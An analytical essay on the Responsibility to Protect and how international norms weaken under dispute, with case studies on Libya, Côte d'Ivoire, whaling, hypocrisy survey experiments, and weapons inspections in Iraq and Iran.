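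Western governments went along with the new emphasis. Norway, for example, wanted to link R2P to peacekeeping, the protection of civilians and the Sustainable Development Goals. But the case for development as a way of preventing atrocities is weak, because poverty does not reliably predict where they will occur. Jarvis cites Gallagher's finding that most atrocities happen in countries with low or medium levels of development, but that the great majority of the poorest countries have had none this century.

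As evidence of the shift, Jarvis reports that speakers mentioned prevention 78 times in the three plenary meetings of 2009 and 197 times in those of 2023. This comparison is crude, because speakers may add to the 2023 total merely by naming the debate, whose official title now includes the words "the prevention of genocide". The quoted statements are better evidence, though Jarvis chose them to illustrate the argument. Prevention had also been part of R2P from the start. The 2001 commission called it the most important dimension of R2P, even though its members spent more of their time on intervention.

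The causal claim is harder to prove. Jarvis shows that agreement on R2P widened while it required less, but both changes could have the same cause. If Russia and China would veto coercion and Western voters no longer wanted it, insisting on the third pillar might have left R2P with fewer supporters without achieving more. Russia's behaviour also fits the claim poorly. In 2023 it urged developing countries not to accept the link between R2P and development aid, which critics of R2P fear is a "Trojan horse" for intervention. This warning suggests that Russia did not consider the norm harmless.

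*Hollow Norms and the Responsibility to Protect* (Aidan Hehir, 2019) doubts that R2P ever had much force to lose. On this view, governments endorsed R2P because it placed no burden on them. They talk mainly about duties at home, and the decision to act abroad stays with the UN Security Council, as before. Even Libya, which should be the best counterexample, gives this view some support. Mark Kersten notes in Good Authority that only France and Colombia referred to R2P in the Council's deliberations on the Libya mandate, and then only to Libya's own responsibility. Canada, which had sponsored the original commission on R2P, declined to use the term for its part in the war. Kersten argues that governments avoided invoking their own responsibility in Libya so that they would not have to act on it in places like Syria. Academics and the UN Secretary-General then hailed the war as a triumph for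 R2P, which tied the norm's reputation to NATO's conduct.

Welsh is more hopeful. She found it "hard to foresee" the death of R2P, but warned that constant disputes over how to apply it were starting to damage its validity, and that counting food and medicine as R2P dilutes the meaning of protection. Gallagher adds a strict definition from earlier research, under which a norm is dead when violations have become the rule and governments no longer refer to it. Governments still refer to R2P, so it is not dead by that definition. A neglected norm can also come back into use. The Genocide Convention lay almost unused through the Cold War, but in December 2023 South Africa relied on it to bring a case against Israel at the International Court of Justice.

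But that definition of survival is easy to meet, and Gallagher thinks R2P is in grave crisis. Recent special advisers on R2P have each served less than three years and complained, mostly in private, of too little support. When Gallagher talked to members of the British government's atrocity prevention hub, which opened in 2022, they either knew little about R2P or avoided the phrase on purpose.

Hehir seems right about the duty to rescue foreigners by force. Governments never accepted it as binding, so they could not really abandon it. Jarvis's account is a better fit for public criticism of abusive governments. Such criticism is easier than going to war, but the new consensus gives diplomats a respectable reason to withhold it.

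### Gaza and Sudan

On 6 July 2026 the General Assembly held its latest debate on R2P. Fifty states and two regional organisations spoke on behalf of 89 countries, according to the Global Centre for the Responsibility to Protect's *Summary of the 2026 UN General Assembly Plenary Meeting* (2026). The year before, the centre counted 58 states and the European Union, speaking for 99 countries. Most speakers in 2026 still endorsed the 2005 commitment. They named fewer country situations than in the past, perhaps because the organisers had limited their speaking time.

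The main exception was Gaza, which twenty speakers, representing 68 states, raised in connection with double standards. Many developing countries, which in 2011 had complained that Western powers did too much in the name of protection, now complained that those powers did too little when an ally was responsible for the harm. Between October 2023 and September 2025, the United States had vetoed six draft resolutions calling for a ceasefire or humanitarian pause in Gaza. A ceasefire followed in October 2025. A year later, more than 100 organisations wrote in a letter published by the Global Centre that Israeli forces had killed over 1,400 people in Gaza since the ceasefire and that no hospital there was fully functioning.

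People who ask for consistency usually think the rule is worth having. Indonesia, which had voted against the R2P agenda item in 2021, called Gaza the doctrine's "most urgent test" in the 2025 debate (Global Issues, *A Growing Gap between Principle and Implementation*, 2025). Pakistan objected in 2026 to "selective" use of the doctrine (Pakistan Today, *Pakistan Urges UN to Apply R2P Without Selectivity*, 2026). But a state can ask for equal treatment without asking for action. Indonesia also told the 2026 meeting that lasting prevention comes through dialogue and development, "not coercion or unilateral sanctions".

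Cuba's delegate repeated the older accusation that governments were using humanitarian aims as a pretext for intervention and regime change, and gave the American embargo on the island as an example (United Nations, *Responsibility to Protect Begins at Home, Speakers Tell General Assembly*, 2026). Other speakers blamed the veto. France and Mexico have persuaded 118 states to back a voluntary promise that permanent members will not use the veto in cases of mass atrocity, but the United States, Russia and China have not joined.

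In November 2024, a year and a half into the war between Sudan's army and the paramilitary Rapid Support Forces, fourteen of the UN Security Council's fifteen members voted for a draft resolution on protecting Sudanese civilians. Russia vetoed it, arguing that their protection was a matter for the Sudanese government. Russia was using the least disputed part of the responsibility to protect, each state's duty to its own people, as a reason for outsiders to stay away. In October 2025 the Rapid Support Forces took the besieged city of El Fasher and killed thousands of its inhabitants.

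## When a dispute over one use turns into rejection of the rule

Most governments that condemned NATO's conduct in Libya continued to endorse the responsibility to protect (R2P). Disputes have done more damage to other rules, a few of which have lost the support of states that once accepted them. Political scientists have tried to explain the difference.

### Arguing about a case and arguing about the rule

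Deitelhoff and Zimmermann think the effect of a dispute depends mainly on whether people are arguing about a norm's application or its validity. Disputes over application are normal, because nobody drafting a rule can foresee every situation, and they usually make the norm more precise. Disputes over validity tend to weaken the norm, because once enough people doubt that anyone should have to follow it, nobody condemns the next breach and more states feel free to commit their own.

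On this account, a dispute over how a norm applies endangers the norm when it turns into a dispute over whether the norm is valid, or when it becomes permanent. A norm needs periods in which everyone knows roughly what it requires. Otherwise, governments cannot tell a violation from a legitimate interpretation, so they have no firm ground for objecting to violations.

Duties to act attract more disputes than prohibitions do. A government can comply with the ban on torture everywhere at once by doing nothing, so lawyers may argue over what counts as torture, but not over who must refrain or when. A duty to protect people whose government is failing them also raises questions about who should step in, how soon, by what means and how much they should sacrifice. R2P's wording is also abstract, since it has to fit every country. Deitelhoff and Zimmermann therefore expected constant argument about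 how to apply it, and in 2013 they saw the controversies over Libya and Syria as part of its normal development.

The claim about validity is nearly true by definition. If a norm is strong when people accept it, a dispute in which they stop accepting it must weaken it. The prediction about application is more interesting, because one might expect any loud public dispute to damage a norm. But the prediction is hard to test, since diplomats seldom attack a popular norm openly. A government that opposes all coercion under R2P can object to each proposed use on its particular facts without admitting that it rejects the principle. It helps to ask which use the government would accept. After Libya, South Africa could point to the mandate it had voted for. Russia would have had more trouble naming an acceptable use, since it vetoed even the extension of a chemical weapons investigation in Syria.

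*Taking stock of theories around norm contestation* (Zähringer 2021) applied the distinction to R2P and found mostly disputes over application. After Libya, many states questioned how the UN had used force, but not its right to use it. R2P's supporters then avoided discussing force. Most of the Secretary-General's annual reports on R2P dealt with states' own duties and with assistance, and only the 2012 report concentrated on collective response. Zähringer fears that if nobody keeps refining the rules on force, objections to particular uses will turn into objections to any use.

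The wider evidence was inconclusive at first. Zähringer notes that a 2019 journal issue measured the robustness of several security norms, including those on torture and chemical weapons, and found no clear pattern. *International Norm Disputes* (2023), which Zimmermann and Deitelhoff wrote with three colleagues, tests their theory more fully by comparing case studies of six disputed norms. Four are contemporary: the ban on torture, R2P, the duty to prosecute mass crimes through the International Criminal Court (ICC), and the moratorium on commercial whaling. The other two concern practices that states once treated as legitimate: the transatlantic slave trade and privateering, in which governments licensed private ships to raid enemy commerce.

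The comparison supports the original argument. Norms were likely to weaken when challengers attacked their core claims, and they stayed robust when challengers disputed their application and the dispute did not become permanent. In the contemporary cases, disputes turned towards the norms' validity because of how people perceived the *procedural fairness* of the international institutions involved. An institution is procedurally fair if it gives those affected by a decision a voice in it and treats them consistently and impartially. In the two historical cases, the challengers' relative power mattered instead.

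Six cases are too few to show how often this happens among norms, but the contrast between the periods makes sense. Governments in the early nineteenth century had few international institutions whose procedures they could resent. Britain turned against the slave trade and had the navy to suppress it. From 1819 Britain and several treaty partners also ran joint courts that ruled on captured slave ships, but the courts relied largely on British patrols to bring the ships in.

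African governments were among the ICC's earliest supporters, and their later quarrel with it shows how a procedural grievance can spread. When the court's prosecutor sought a warrant for Omar al-Bashir, the African Union asked the Security Council to suspend the proceedings, as the court's statute allows. The Council did not act. In July 2009, four months after the court issued the warrant, the African Union decided that its members would not help arrest him, citing the unanswered request. African leaders also had an obvious interest in protecting a fellow head of state, so the unanswered request may not have been the whole reason.

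### Whaling becomes a matter of principle

Commercial whaling is the clearest example of a dispute that came to be about whether the rule itself was valid. The states that formed the International Whaling Commission in the 1940s wanted to conserve whales so that the industry could keep hunting them. The commission set its quotas too high, and whale stocks collapsed. In the 1970s environmental groups began campaigning to end the hunt altogether. They won over the United States and other former whaling nations. Because changing the commission's rules took a three-quarters majority, they also pushed to admit developing countries that did not hunt whales. In 1982 the commission adopted a moratorium on commercial whaling. The United States threatened to ban seafood from countries that kept hunting or to take away their fishing rights in American waters, and by the end of the decade commercial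 whaling had stopped.

The first disputes concerned the exemptions to the moratorium. Indigenous communities could still hunt for subsistence, and governments could issue permits for scientific research. The Makah, a Native American people in Washington State, wanted a quota even though they had not hunted whales for about seventy years. They pointed out that industrial whalers had wiped out the stock off their coast. Japan went on killing whales under research permits and argued at length that this was legal. Neither the Makah nor Japan was attacking the moratorium itself.

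This changed in the 1990s. Anti-whaling governments had justified the moratorium as a temporary measure while scientists worked out how many whales were left. Scientists then found that some populations, including minke whales, were not endangered, and the commission's Scientific Committee proposed ways to relax the ban. Anti-whaling members blocked or delayed these proposals. It now looked to the whaling states as if conservation had been a pretext for the belief that nobody should kill whales at all.

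Governments with no whaling industry also opposed the moratorium. Several Caribbean and African states defended a right to use their own natural resources, and opponents of the moratorium presented it as former colonial powers deciding what the rest of the world could eat. They also called the United States hypocritical because Americans eat so much meat. Japan copied its opponents' tactics and recruited small developing states to the commission. In 2006 the pro-whaling side passed a declaration against the moratorium by one vote, but it needed a much larger majority to lift the ban.

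Very little money was at stake. Norway resumed commercial whaling in 1993 and Iceland in 2006, but in 2012 they caught only 516 minke whales between them, and people in the whaling countries were eating less and less whale meat. Deitelhoff and Zimmermann attribute the shift to two causes. Threats of sanctions and attacks on whaling ships angered the public in countries that saw themselves as environmentally responsible. The commission also had no body that could rule on disputed points, and its voting rules prevented either side from changing anything.

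Later events only partly support the second explanation. In 2014 the International Court of Justice ruled that Japan's Antarctic programme did not count as scientific research. The ruling settled the most bitter dispute over how the rules applied, but it did not address Japan's objection to the moratorium itself. In 2018 the commission's members rejected a Japanese proposal to allow some commercial whaling again, by 41 votes to 27, and Japan left the following year. Since then it has hunted commercially in its own waters but no longer sends whaling ships to the Antarctic. An impartial ruling may help much more while both sides still accept the rule than after one of them has stopped accepting it.

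### Can misuse strengthen a norm?

A government that abuses a norm gives its opponents an argument against the norm itself. But Stefan and Weiss (2010), in *Misrepresenting R2P and Advancing Norms*, argued that misuse can also advance a norm, because other states then have to explain why it does not apply. They examined three cases where almost everyone except the state invoking R2P disputed its use: Iraq in 2003, Georgia in 2008 and Myanmar in 2008.

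Defenders of the Iraq invasion pointed to Saddam Hussein's cruelty towards his own people, especially after the invaders failed to find the weapons they had gone to war over. Weiss answered this argument at a seminar in Singapore, according to the host school's summary (RSIS, 2010). He said Saddam's forces had committed mass atrocities against Kurds in the late 1980s and Shiites in the early 1990s, but nothing on that scale was happening when the coalition invaded.

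In August 2008 Russian troops drove Georgia's army out of the breakaway region of South Ossetia and pushed on into the rest of the country. Russian leaders accused Georgia of genocide, and Foreign Minister Sergei Lavrov said Russia was exercising its responsibility to protect (R2P). Crisis Group's *Russia and the 'Responsibility to Protect'* (2008) objected that Russia's main stated purpose was to protect its own citizens. R2P does not cover a state that sends troops abroad to protect its nationals, and the 2005 agreement on R2P requires the Security Council to approve any use of force. Russia had complained when force was used over Kosovo without that approval. It had also sent about 20,000 troops and 100 tanks, and bombed targets well outside South Ossetia.

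The French proposal on Myanmar was probably sincere. In May 2008 a cyclone killed more than 100,000 people there, and the military government obstructed foreign aid. The French foreign minister, Bernard Kouchner, wanted the Security Council to authorise aid deliveries without the government's consent. Most other governments replied that R2P covered four crimes, which did not include natural disasters. The 2001 commission had included them, so this reply cleared up a real ambiguity. Deitelhoff and Zimmermann write that after the debate, governments understood that a disaster falls outside R2P unless the affected country's government is itself responsible for massive harm to its people.

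Each argument made R2P's limits clearer. A state could not rely on it to punish past atrocities, to rescue its own citizens abroad or to force aid on a country after a storm. Weiss even took Russia's use of R2P's language as a sign that the norm was firmly established, since borrowing from a norm nobody respected would be pointless. Crisis Group was more worried and called every misapplication, "genuine or cynical", an occasion for alarm, because governments might conclude that R2P was one more excuse for major powers to impose their will on other states.

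Clarifying a norm also does little to restrain the state that abused it. In February 2022 Vladimir Putin again alleged genocide, this time in eastern Ukraine, to justify a much larger invasion. But the earlier debates did keep other governments from confusing the norm with Russia's conduct.

They could not do this with Libya, because the intervening states had the Council's authorisation, which three African members had voted for, and some of R2P's best-known supporters had celebrated the operation. It was also harder to find a lesson that would improve the rule. The lesson from Georgia was that a state should go to the Council first, but the coalition in Libya had done so. A sceptical government could reasonably conclude that the Council's approval did not protect against regime change and that it would be safer to withhold approval next time. Brazil's proposal for limits and monitoring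 might have answered this worry, but it failed. An authorised operation that exceeds its mandate may therefore harm a norm more than a flagrant abuse that everyone condemns.

### Two leaders removed in 2011

Outside forces helped to remove leaders in both Libya and Côte d'Ivoire that year, but African governments reacted very differently to the two interventions. Dembinski (2017), in *Procedural justice and global order*, uses the contrast to test whether procedural fairness affects what governments will accept.

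In November 2010 President Laurent Gbagbo lost a run-off election to Alassane Ouattara, who won 54.1 percent of the vote according to the electoral commission. The head of the Constitutional Council, an ally of Gbagbo, threw out about 600,000 ballots from the north and declared Gbagbo the winner. The UN's representative, whose job included certifying the election, confirmed Ouattara's victory. Gbagbo refused to leave and turned militias on Ouattara's supporters. In April 2011, after French and UN helicopters attacked Gbagbo's forces and residence, Ouattara's fighters captured him.

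| | Libya | Côte d'Ivoire |
|---|---|---|
| Council authorises force | 17 March 2011 | 30 March 2011 |
| Stated purpose | Protecting civilians | Protecting civilians |
| Outside forces | NATO and its partners | French troops and UN peacekeepers |
| African Union's role | Bombing began before its mediators could travel | Its panel investigated and negotiated before the attack |
| African Union's response | Accused the coalition of abusing the mandate | Welcomed the outcome |

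French and UN officials insisted that they had acted only to protect civilians. A French military spokesman said that his tanks had deployed along a strategic road that happened to lead to Gbagbo's residence. Few observers believed that the UN and France had removed Gbagbo unintentionally, just as few had believed this of NATO and Gaddafi. The Security Council had also told the peacekeepers in Côte d'Ivoire to be impartial, so critics had good grounds to call civilian protection a pretext. Yet African reactions were mostly favourable, sometimes restrained and almost nowhere hostile.

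Dembinski explains the difference with research on how people respond to authority. In the 1970s the psychologist John Thibaut and the lawyer Laurens Walker found that people involved in lawsuits were more willing to accept a verdict against them if they had been able to present their case. Gerald Leventhal later added other marks of a fair process, such as consistent treatment, impartial judges and accurate information. There are two main theories of why procedure matters so much. One is that people rely on others for things they want, and a fair process reassures them that they will get their share over time. The other, proposed by Allan Lind and Tom Tyler, is that people judge their standing in a group by how its authorities treat them, so when they are ignored they feel insulted as well as at risk of losing out.

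A fair process also lets people check a decision they cannot easily judge from outside. A government watching the Security Council cannot see whether the Council's members have applied a vague norm honestly or pursued their own aims. It has some basis for judging this if its own representatives have taken part in the discussion.

African governments had asked for this kind of involvement well before 2011. The African Union's founding treaty, adopted in 2000, gave the organisation a right to intervene in member states in cases of genocide, war crimes and crimes against humanity. In 2005 its members supported R2P but insisted that regional organisations should decide on interventions in their own regions. Dembinski reads this as a demand for control over outsiders rather than an attempt to prevent interventions. The same governments also accepted that UN peacekeepers might use force to protect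 civilians, provided the UN consulted them closely.

The African Union was deeply involved in Côte d'Ivoire. South Africa wanted the rivals to share power, and its president, Jacob Zuma, was at first sympathetic to Gbagbo. After one mediator failed, the African Union appointed a panel of five presidents, including Zuma. The panel found that the Constitutional Council's case was not credible, that Gbagbo would not serve under his rival and that the country was close to widespread violence. The African Union recognised Ouattara as president on 10 March 2011. Only then did France and Nigeria draft the resolution under which the UN and French forces acted. The African Union did not get the compromise it wanted, but it accepted the result and continued to include civilian protection in the mandates of its own missions.

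The coalition in Libya had bypassed the African Union's peace plan, and African complaints were largely about this. The Ugandan president, Yoweri Museveni, said that Western countries were acting as if might were right, and more than 200 African intellectuals signed a letter protesting that the continent had no say in resolving its own problems. Many African leaders had privately or publicly suggested that Gaddafi would have to go, so they were not simply defending him.

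Some of the African Union's reactions hurt its own interests. It boycotted the meetings in Paris and London where the coalition coordinated its policy, and so gave up what influence it might have had there. In July it recommended that its members ignore the ICC's warrant for Gaddafi. In experiments, individuals often show this sort of defiance after being treated unfairly, though Dembinski offers the African Union's behaviour only as anecdotal evidence for that part of the theory.

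Liking for Gaddafi probably doesn't explain why African leaders objected to his removal but not to Gbagbo's. Gaddafi had paid for much of the African Union's work, but he had also financed rebels in their countries, and many of them feared and loathed him. Gbagbo had powerful friends and a reputation for standing up to France. African leaders might have found it more acceptable to remove Gbagbo because he had lost an election, but Dembinski answers that African organisations normally respond to stolen elections by arranging a compromise, as South Africa first tried to do. Nor does it seem that African governments had never shared the Western understanding of R2P and had always put the safety of rulers first. Before 2011 both African and Western governments regarded force as a last resort, and if African governments had considered heads of state untouchable, they would have objected to Gbagbo's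 removal as well.

The reply about elections is the weakest of these. It shows that African organisations would not have proposed removing Gbagbo by force, but they may still have minded less when others used force against a man they had declared the loser. By April the African Union recognised Ouattara as president, so the UN and France were helping someone it regarded as the lawful head of state, while the coalition in Libya was helping rebels against a government the African Union still recognised. UN peacekeepers had also been in Côte d'Ivoire since 2004, and the decisive attacks there took days, whereas NATO bombed Libya for seven months.

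It is also unclear why including African governments made the difference. The panel gave them a voice, but it also gave five presidents first-hand evidence that Gbagbo had lost and would not compromise. Perhaps that evidence persuaded them, and they would have accepted the same outcome if they had obtained the evidence some other way.

A third case, the January 2017 intervention in Gambia, does not help us choose between the two explanations. West African states sent in troops to make Yahya Jammeh give up power after he lost an election, and other African governments supported them. Both explanations predict that support, because Jammeh had lost and the region led the intervention. A better test would be an intervention in which outsiders ignored the region and removed an election loser, or fully consulted the region and removed a ruler whose right to rule nobody disputed.

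Dembinski goes too far in considering the two cases similar enough for each to show what would have happened in the other under a different procedure. But the African Union had asked for a say years before, complained specifically about being denied one in Libya, and accepted an outcome it had not wanted in Côte d'Ivoire. Exclusion was probably a large part of why it was angry, even if it would have found Gaddafi's removal harder to accept than Gbagbo's anyway.

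### Testing charges of hypocrisy on the public

Survey experiments can change one detail of a dispute and keep the rest the same, which is impossible with a real case such as the African Union's exclusion in 2011. In August and September 2021, researchers gave 2,452 American adults two invented news reports set in 2027. In one, a foreign government secretly funded a candidate in a French presidential election. In the other, it abused refugees in detention centres. In both, the US government criticised the offender and threatened to punish it.

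Some participants then read that the accused government had declined to comment. Others read that it had accused the United States of double standards and that independent fact-checkers had confirmed its claims about American conduct. The reply cited either similar American conduct that was ongoing, similar conduct from the 1930s, 1940s or 1950s, or an unrelated issue, the torture of terrorism suspects. All three replies reduced approval of the US government's response, and the two about similar conduct also reduced support for sanctions.

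| American conduct mentioned in the reply | Fall in approval of the US response | Fall in support for sanctions |
|---|---|---|
| Similar and recent | 18 points | 10 points |
| Similar but decades old | 13 points | 9 points |
| Unrelated | 7 points | No significant change |

These are large effects for a few sentences of text, and they hardly depended on who made the charge. It was about as effective coming from Russia as from Germany. The researchers estimated that nearly a third of the fall in approval happened because participants no longer believed that American criticism reflected a genuine commitment to democracy or human rights, which is the belief that a charge of pretext attacks.

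A second experiment in January 2022, with 3,200 American adults, added replies from the US government. In the election story, no reply made a significant difference. In the refugee story, admitting fault and describing improvements reduced the damage to approval by 11 points, and pointing to America's wider record of helping refugees reduced it by 8, but calling the charge a distraction did not help. The fact-checkers always confirmed the charge, so these experiments show the effect of true accusations of hypocrisy but do not establish whether false ones would work as well.

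They also tested Americans' opinions of their own government, but disputes over international norms often depend on countries that have not taken sides. Chaudoin and Lim (2025), in *Persuasion and Backlash from International Law in Global Swing States*, surveyed 6,742 people in India, Indonesia, South Africa and Turkey in October 2024. All respondents read that Russia had invaded Ukraine in 2022. One group also read that the United States had accused Russian leaders of war crimes, and another read that the ICC had done so.

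On average, the American accusation made people slightly less likely to believe that Russia had committed war crimes and less willing to support sanctions. The same accusation from the ICC had almost no average effect on belief in Russia's guilt, though it persuaded some groups of participants.

It may seem odd that an accusation can make someone look more innocent, but this can happen without any irrationality. In Chaudoin and Lim's model, people start with some belief about whether the accused is guilty and some belief about how often the accuser's statements are true. Let *p* be the probability a person gives to guilt before hearing the accusation, and *a* the probability that what the accuser says is accurate. Afterwards the probability of guilt is

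*pa* / (*pa* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *a*)).

Suppose someone thinks there is a 60 percent chance that Russia is guilty. If she expects the ICC to be right 70 percent of the time, its accusation raises her estimate to about 78 percent. If she expects the United States to be right only 30 percent of the time, its accusation lowers her estimate to about 39 percent. An accusation lowers her estimate whenever *a* is below one half, so in those cases the accuser would do better to say nothing.

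Neither set of experiments measured whether people still supported the underlying rule, so they cannot show whether a dispute over one use becomes a dispute over the rule's validity. They do suggest how one accusation may affect the next. In the survey by Chaudoin and Lim, accusing Russia lowered trust in the United States as a source of information and raised trust in the ICC. If people react the same way outside surveys, they will be less likely to believe each new accusation from a distrusted government, even when it is true.

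## Weapons inspections accused of serving war and espionage: Iraq and Iran

Governments that distrust an accuser may still believe international inspectors, but only while the inspectors seem independent, and their work makes independence hard to keep.

Weapons inspectors have to search places the state wants to keep them out of, because that is where it would hide a weapon. They also depend on tips from other governments' intelligence services, often those most hostile to the state, and whoever supplies a tip can steer the search. An inspector who searches a security headquarters for missile documents also learns where the guards sit and which radios they use. These risks give a state reason to refuse such visits even when it has nothing to hide, so a state that is hiding weapons can cite them too.

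### UNSCOM and its borrowed inspectors

In April 1991, weeks after a coalition had driven Iraq out of Kuwait, the UN Security Council ordered Iraq to give up its chemical and biological weapons and any missile with a range above 150 kilometres. It created the UN Special Commission (UNSCOM) to oversee this, and made the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) responsible for nuclear disarmament. Iraq could not sell oil freely until the Council agreed that it had complied.

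UNSCOM depended on governments to lend it staff and equipment. They sent weapons specialists and kept paying their salaries, and the United States provided a U-2 spy plane. The specialists gave UNSCOM expertise that the UN lacked, and its inspectors supervised the destruction of more than 38,000 chemical munitions. But Iraq lied to the inspectors for years. It denied until 1995 that it had made biological weapons, and it had secretly destroyed many of its other weapons in 1991, so nobody could count how many had been destroyed.

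Iraq's lies led UNSCOM to use methods that were hard to tell from espionage. It suspected the units that guarded Saddam Hussein of moving hidden material, and from 1996 some inspectors carried scanners to record those units' radio traffic. The recordings would also have helped anyone planning a coup or an air strike. UNSCOM could not decode them itself, so it passed them to American, British and Israeli intelligence.

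In January 1999 *The Washington Post* and *The Boston Globe* reported that the United States had used this eavesdropping in its own efforts against the Iraqi government. In March the *Post* described a second operation, which UNSCOM had not known about. American agents working on the commission's remote cameras had hidden equipment in the camera system to intercept Iraqi military communications. For years Iraq had accused UNSCOM of spying, and many diplomats had treated this as an excuse. Given what Iraq had concealed, they were right, but the accusation was also partly true.

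By then UNSCOM had left Iraq. On 15 December 1998 its chairman, the Australian diplomat Richard Butler, reported that Iraq was still not cooperating fully. He withdrew his inspectors on American advice, and about a day after the report American and British forces began four days of strikes. The strikes hit suspected weapons sites, but also Saddam's security services and Republican Guard. Russia accused Butler of writing the report to justify the bombing. Iraq never let UNSCOM back in.

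Washington had also weakened Iraq's reason to comply. The 1991 resolution offered to end the oil embargo if Iraq disarmed, but in March 1997 Secretary of State Madeleine Albright said the United States did not agree that sanctions should end once Iraq had met its weapons obligations. In October 1998 Congress made removing Saddam official American policy. Continuing the pressure after a target complies is one sign of bad faith. Iraq never fully complied, so nobody can be sure what Washington would have done if it had, but Iraqi officials had good reason to expect that cooperating with inspections would not end the pressure.

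### A commission that employed its own staff

The Security Council replaced UNSCOM in December 1999 with the UN Monitoring, Verification and Inspection Commission (UNMOVIC). Its inspectors were UN employees, whom the UN Charter forbids to take instructions from any government. The Council told the commission to recruit them from as many countries as possible, and their salaries came out of Iraq's oil revenue, which the UN already controlled. The chairman, the Swedish diplomat Hans Blix, decided that governments could give him intelligence but would get nothing in return beyond what he reported to the Council.

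Some former UNSCOM inspectors complained that these rules shut out the best specialists, who mostly worked for governments. More seriously, the new design did not persuade Iraq to let inspectors in. Russia, China, France and Malaysia had abstained on the resolution, and Iraq refused to admit UNMOVIC for almost three years. It agreed in September 2002, when the United States was openly preparing to invade. Blix himself attributed the change to military pressure.

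So the inspectors' independence did not persuade Saddam to cooperate. It mattered later, because nobody could plausibly call Blix an agent of either side when he had to tell the Security Council things Washington did not want to hear.

### Inspectors against governments in 2003

UNMOVIC returned to Iraq on 27 November 2002 and carried out 731 inspections at 411 sites before it had to leave in March 2003. American and British leaders had already concluded that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction. In August 2002 Vice President Dick Cheney said there was "no doubt" that Saddam had them, and that sending inspectors back would give no assurance of his compliance.

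The Iraq Survey Group, a mainly American team of more than a thousand people, searched the country after the invasion. Its final report, which the former UNSCOM deputy chairman Charles Duelfer delivered in 2004, allows a comparison.

| Claim in Washington or London | Inspectors' reports before the war | Survey Group's findings |
|---|---|---|
| Iraq is rebuilding its nuclear weapons programme and has bought aluminium tubes for it | IAEA: no evidence of a revival; the tubes were probably for rockets | The programme ended in 1991 |
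| Iraq has tried to buy uranium in Africa | IAEA: documents describing a deal with Niger are forgeries | No evidence that Iraq sought uranium abroad after 1991 |
| Iraq makes biological weapons in mobile laboratories | UNMOVIC: no sign of them | No such laboratories |
| Iraq has a stockpile of chemical weapons | UNMOVIC: only a few empty munitions, but Iraq has not accounted for everything | Iraq destroyed its stockpile in 1991; only old, abandoned munitions remained |

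On 27 January 2003 Blix told the Council that Iraq had still not genuinely accepted disarmament, and he has since said that he suspected it was hiding weapons. But he reported what his inspectors found. They established that one type of Iraqi missile could fly farther than allowed, and Iraq began destroying those missiles on 1 March. On 7 March Blix said that resolving the remaining questions would take months, not weeks or years. The United States and Britain invaded less than two weeks later.

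Part of the case for war came from the inspectors' work. UNSCOM's last reports had listed material that Iraq could not account for, such as growth medium for bacteria. In his January 2003 State of the Union address, George W. Bush said the UN had concluded that Iraq had enough material for over 25,000 litres of anthrax. UNSCOM had estimated what Iraq might have produced but could not prove it had destroyed. A gap in the records can mean a hidden weapon, but it can also mean a weapon destroyed without a record, which is mostly what had happened in Iraq.

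Many officials in Washington and London sincerely believed the weapons existed, so the case for war was not entirely invented. But private records suggest another aim. According to minutes published by a British newspaper in 2005, the head of British foreign intelligence told Tony Blair in July 2002, after a visit to Washington, that Bush wanted to remove Saddam by force and that "the intelligence and facts were being fixed around the policy". If disarmament had been the only goal, the governments could have waited the few months that Blix had asked for.

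The inspectors' accuracy had not stopped the war, but their reputation for it survived and their standing rose afterwards, while that of the governments fell. The IAEA and its director, Mohamed ElBaradei, won the Nobel Peace Prize in 2005. In Britain, the Chilcot inquiry concluded in 2016 that the invasion had not been a last resort. The damage also spread to unrelated cases such as Syria. Before British MPs rejected strikes there in 2013, David Cameron admitted to them that Iraq had poisoned public opinion.

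### What the IAEA found in Iran

The IAEA's current dispute with Iran grew out of an Israeli lead. In January 2018, Israeli agents took an archive of nuclear documents from a warehouse in Tehran. That September, Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu named a second warehouse, in the Turquzabad district, and urged the agency to inspect it.

The agency tested the lead before relying on it. Inspectors visited Turquzabad in 2019, then Varamin and Marivan in 2020. They found processed uranium particles at all three sites, according to an earlier report by the IAEA (2025). At a fourth site, Lavisan-Shian, extensive clearance work had left them little to sample. Iran had declared no nuclear material at any of these sites, though as a member of the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) without nuclear weapons it must declare all such material to the agency.

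In November 2024 the agency's 35-member Board of Governors requested a full assessment by spring 2025, according to the introduction to the IAEA's May 2025 report. The United States, Britain, France and Germany had sponsored the request. The agency's director, Rafael Grossi, delivered the assessment on 31 May. Its central conclusion, quoted in Reuters' *Iran had secret activities with undeclared nuclear material*, was that three of the sites had belonged to an "undeclared structured nuclear programme" that Iran ran until the early 2000s. The agency also concluded that Iran had kept leftover material or contaminated equipment at Turquzabad until 2018 and then moved it to an unknown place.

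Grossi also reported, in Iran's favour, that the agency had no credible indications of an ongoing structured programme of this kind. His main worry about the present was Iran's growing stock of uranium enriched to 60 percent. Power reactors mostly use uranium enriched to less than 5 percent, and weapons use about 90 percent.

Within days, Iran argued in its *Communication from the Permanent Mission of the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025) that the assessment rested on forged documents from Israel, a state that had sabotaged Iranian facilities and killed Iranian scientists. It pointed out that in 2015 the Board had closed its inquiry into past weapons work, and that the NPT does not forbid enrichment to 60 percent. It blamed the particles on sabotage and accused the Western sponsors of abusing the Board's mandate "for extraneous ends".

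Iran is right that the treaty sets no limit on enrichment, and a government has reason to object when evidence comes from its enemy. But the Board closed the file in 2015, before anyone had sampled Turquzabad, and new evidence is a normal reason to reopen a case. The uranium particles also came from the agency's own samples, and Iran did not deny that they were there. Iran's sabotage theory does not explain why trucks and containers left the site before inspectors arrived, though Iran denies that any intact containers were removed. Iran's objection is stronger where the agency relied on photographs and documents, as it partly did at Marivan.

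There was spying on Iran's side too. The Institute for Science and International Security (2025), an American research group that called for Iran's referral to the Security Council, pointed to a passage in the report about Iran obtaining a confidential agency document.

### The vote and the bombs

On 12 June 2025 the Board found Iran in non-compliance with its safeguards agreement by 19 votes to 3, with 11 abstentions (UN Geneva, 2025). DW reported that Russia, China and Burkina Faso voted against, and that Iran responded by announcing a new enrichment site. Israel began bombing Iran's nuclear facilities the next day. The United States joined on 22 June, and the war lasted twelve days.

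According to the IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025), the Board postponed the formal report to the Security Council, asked Iran for explanations and access, and backed the negotiations then under way between Washington and Tehran. Its text did not call for force. The next round was due on 15 June, but the bombing ended the talks and most of the inspections, both of which the Board had asked for.

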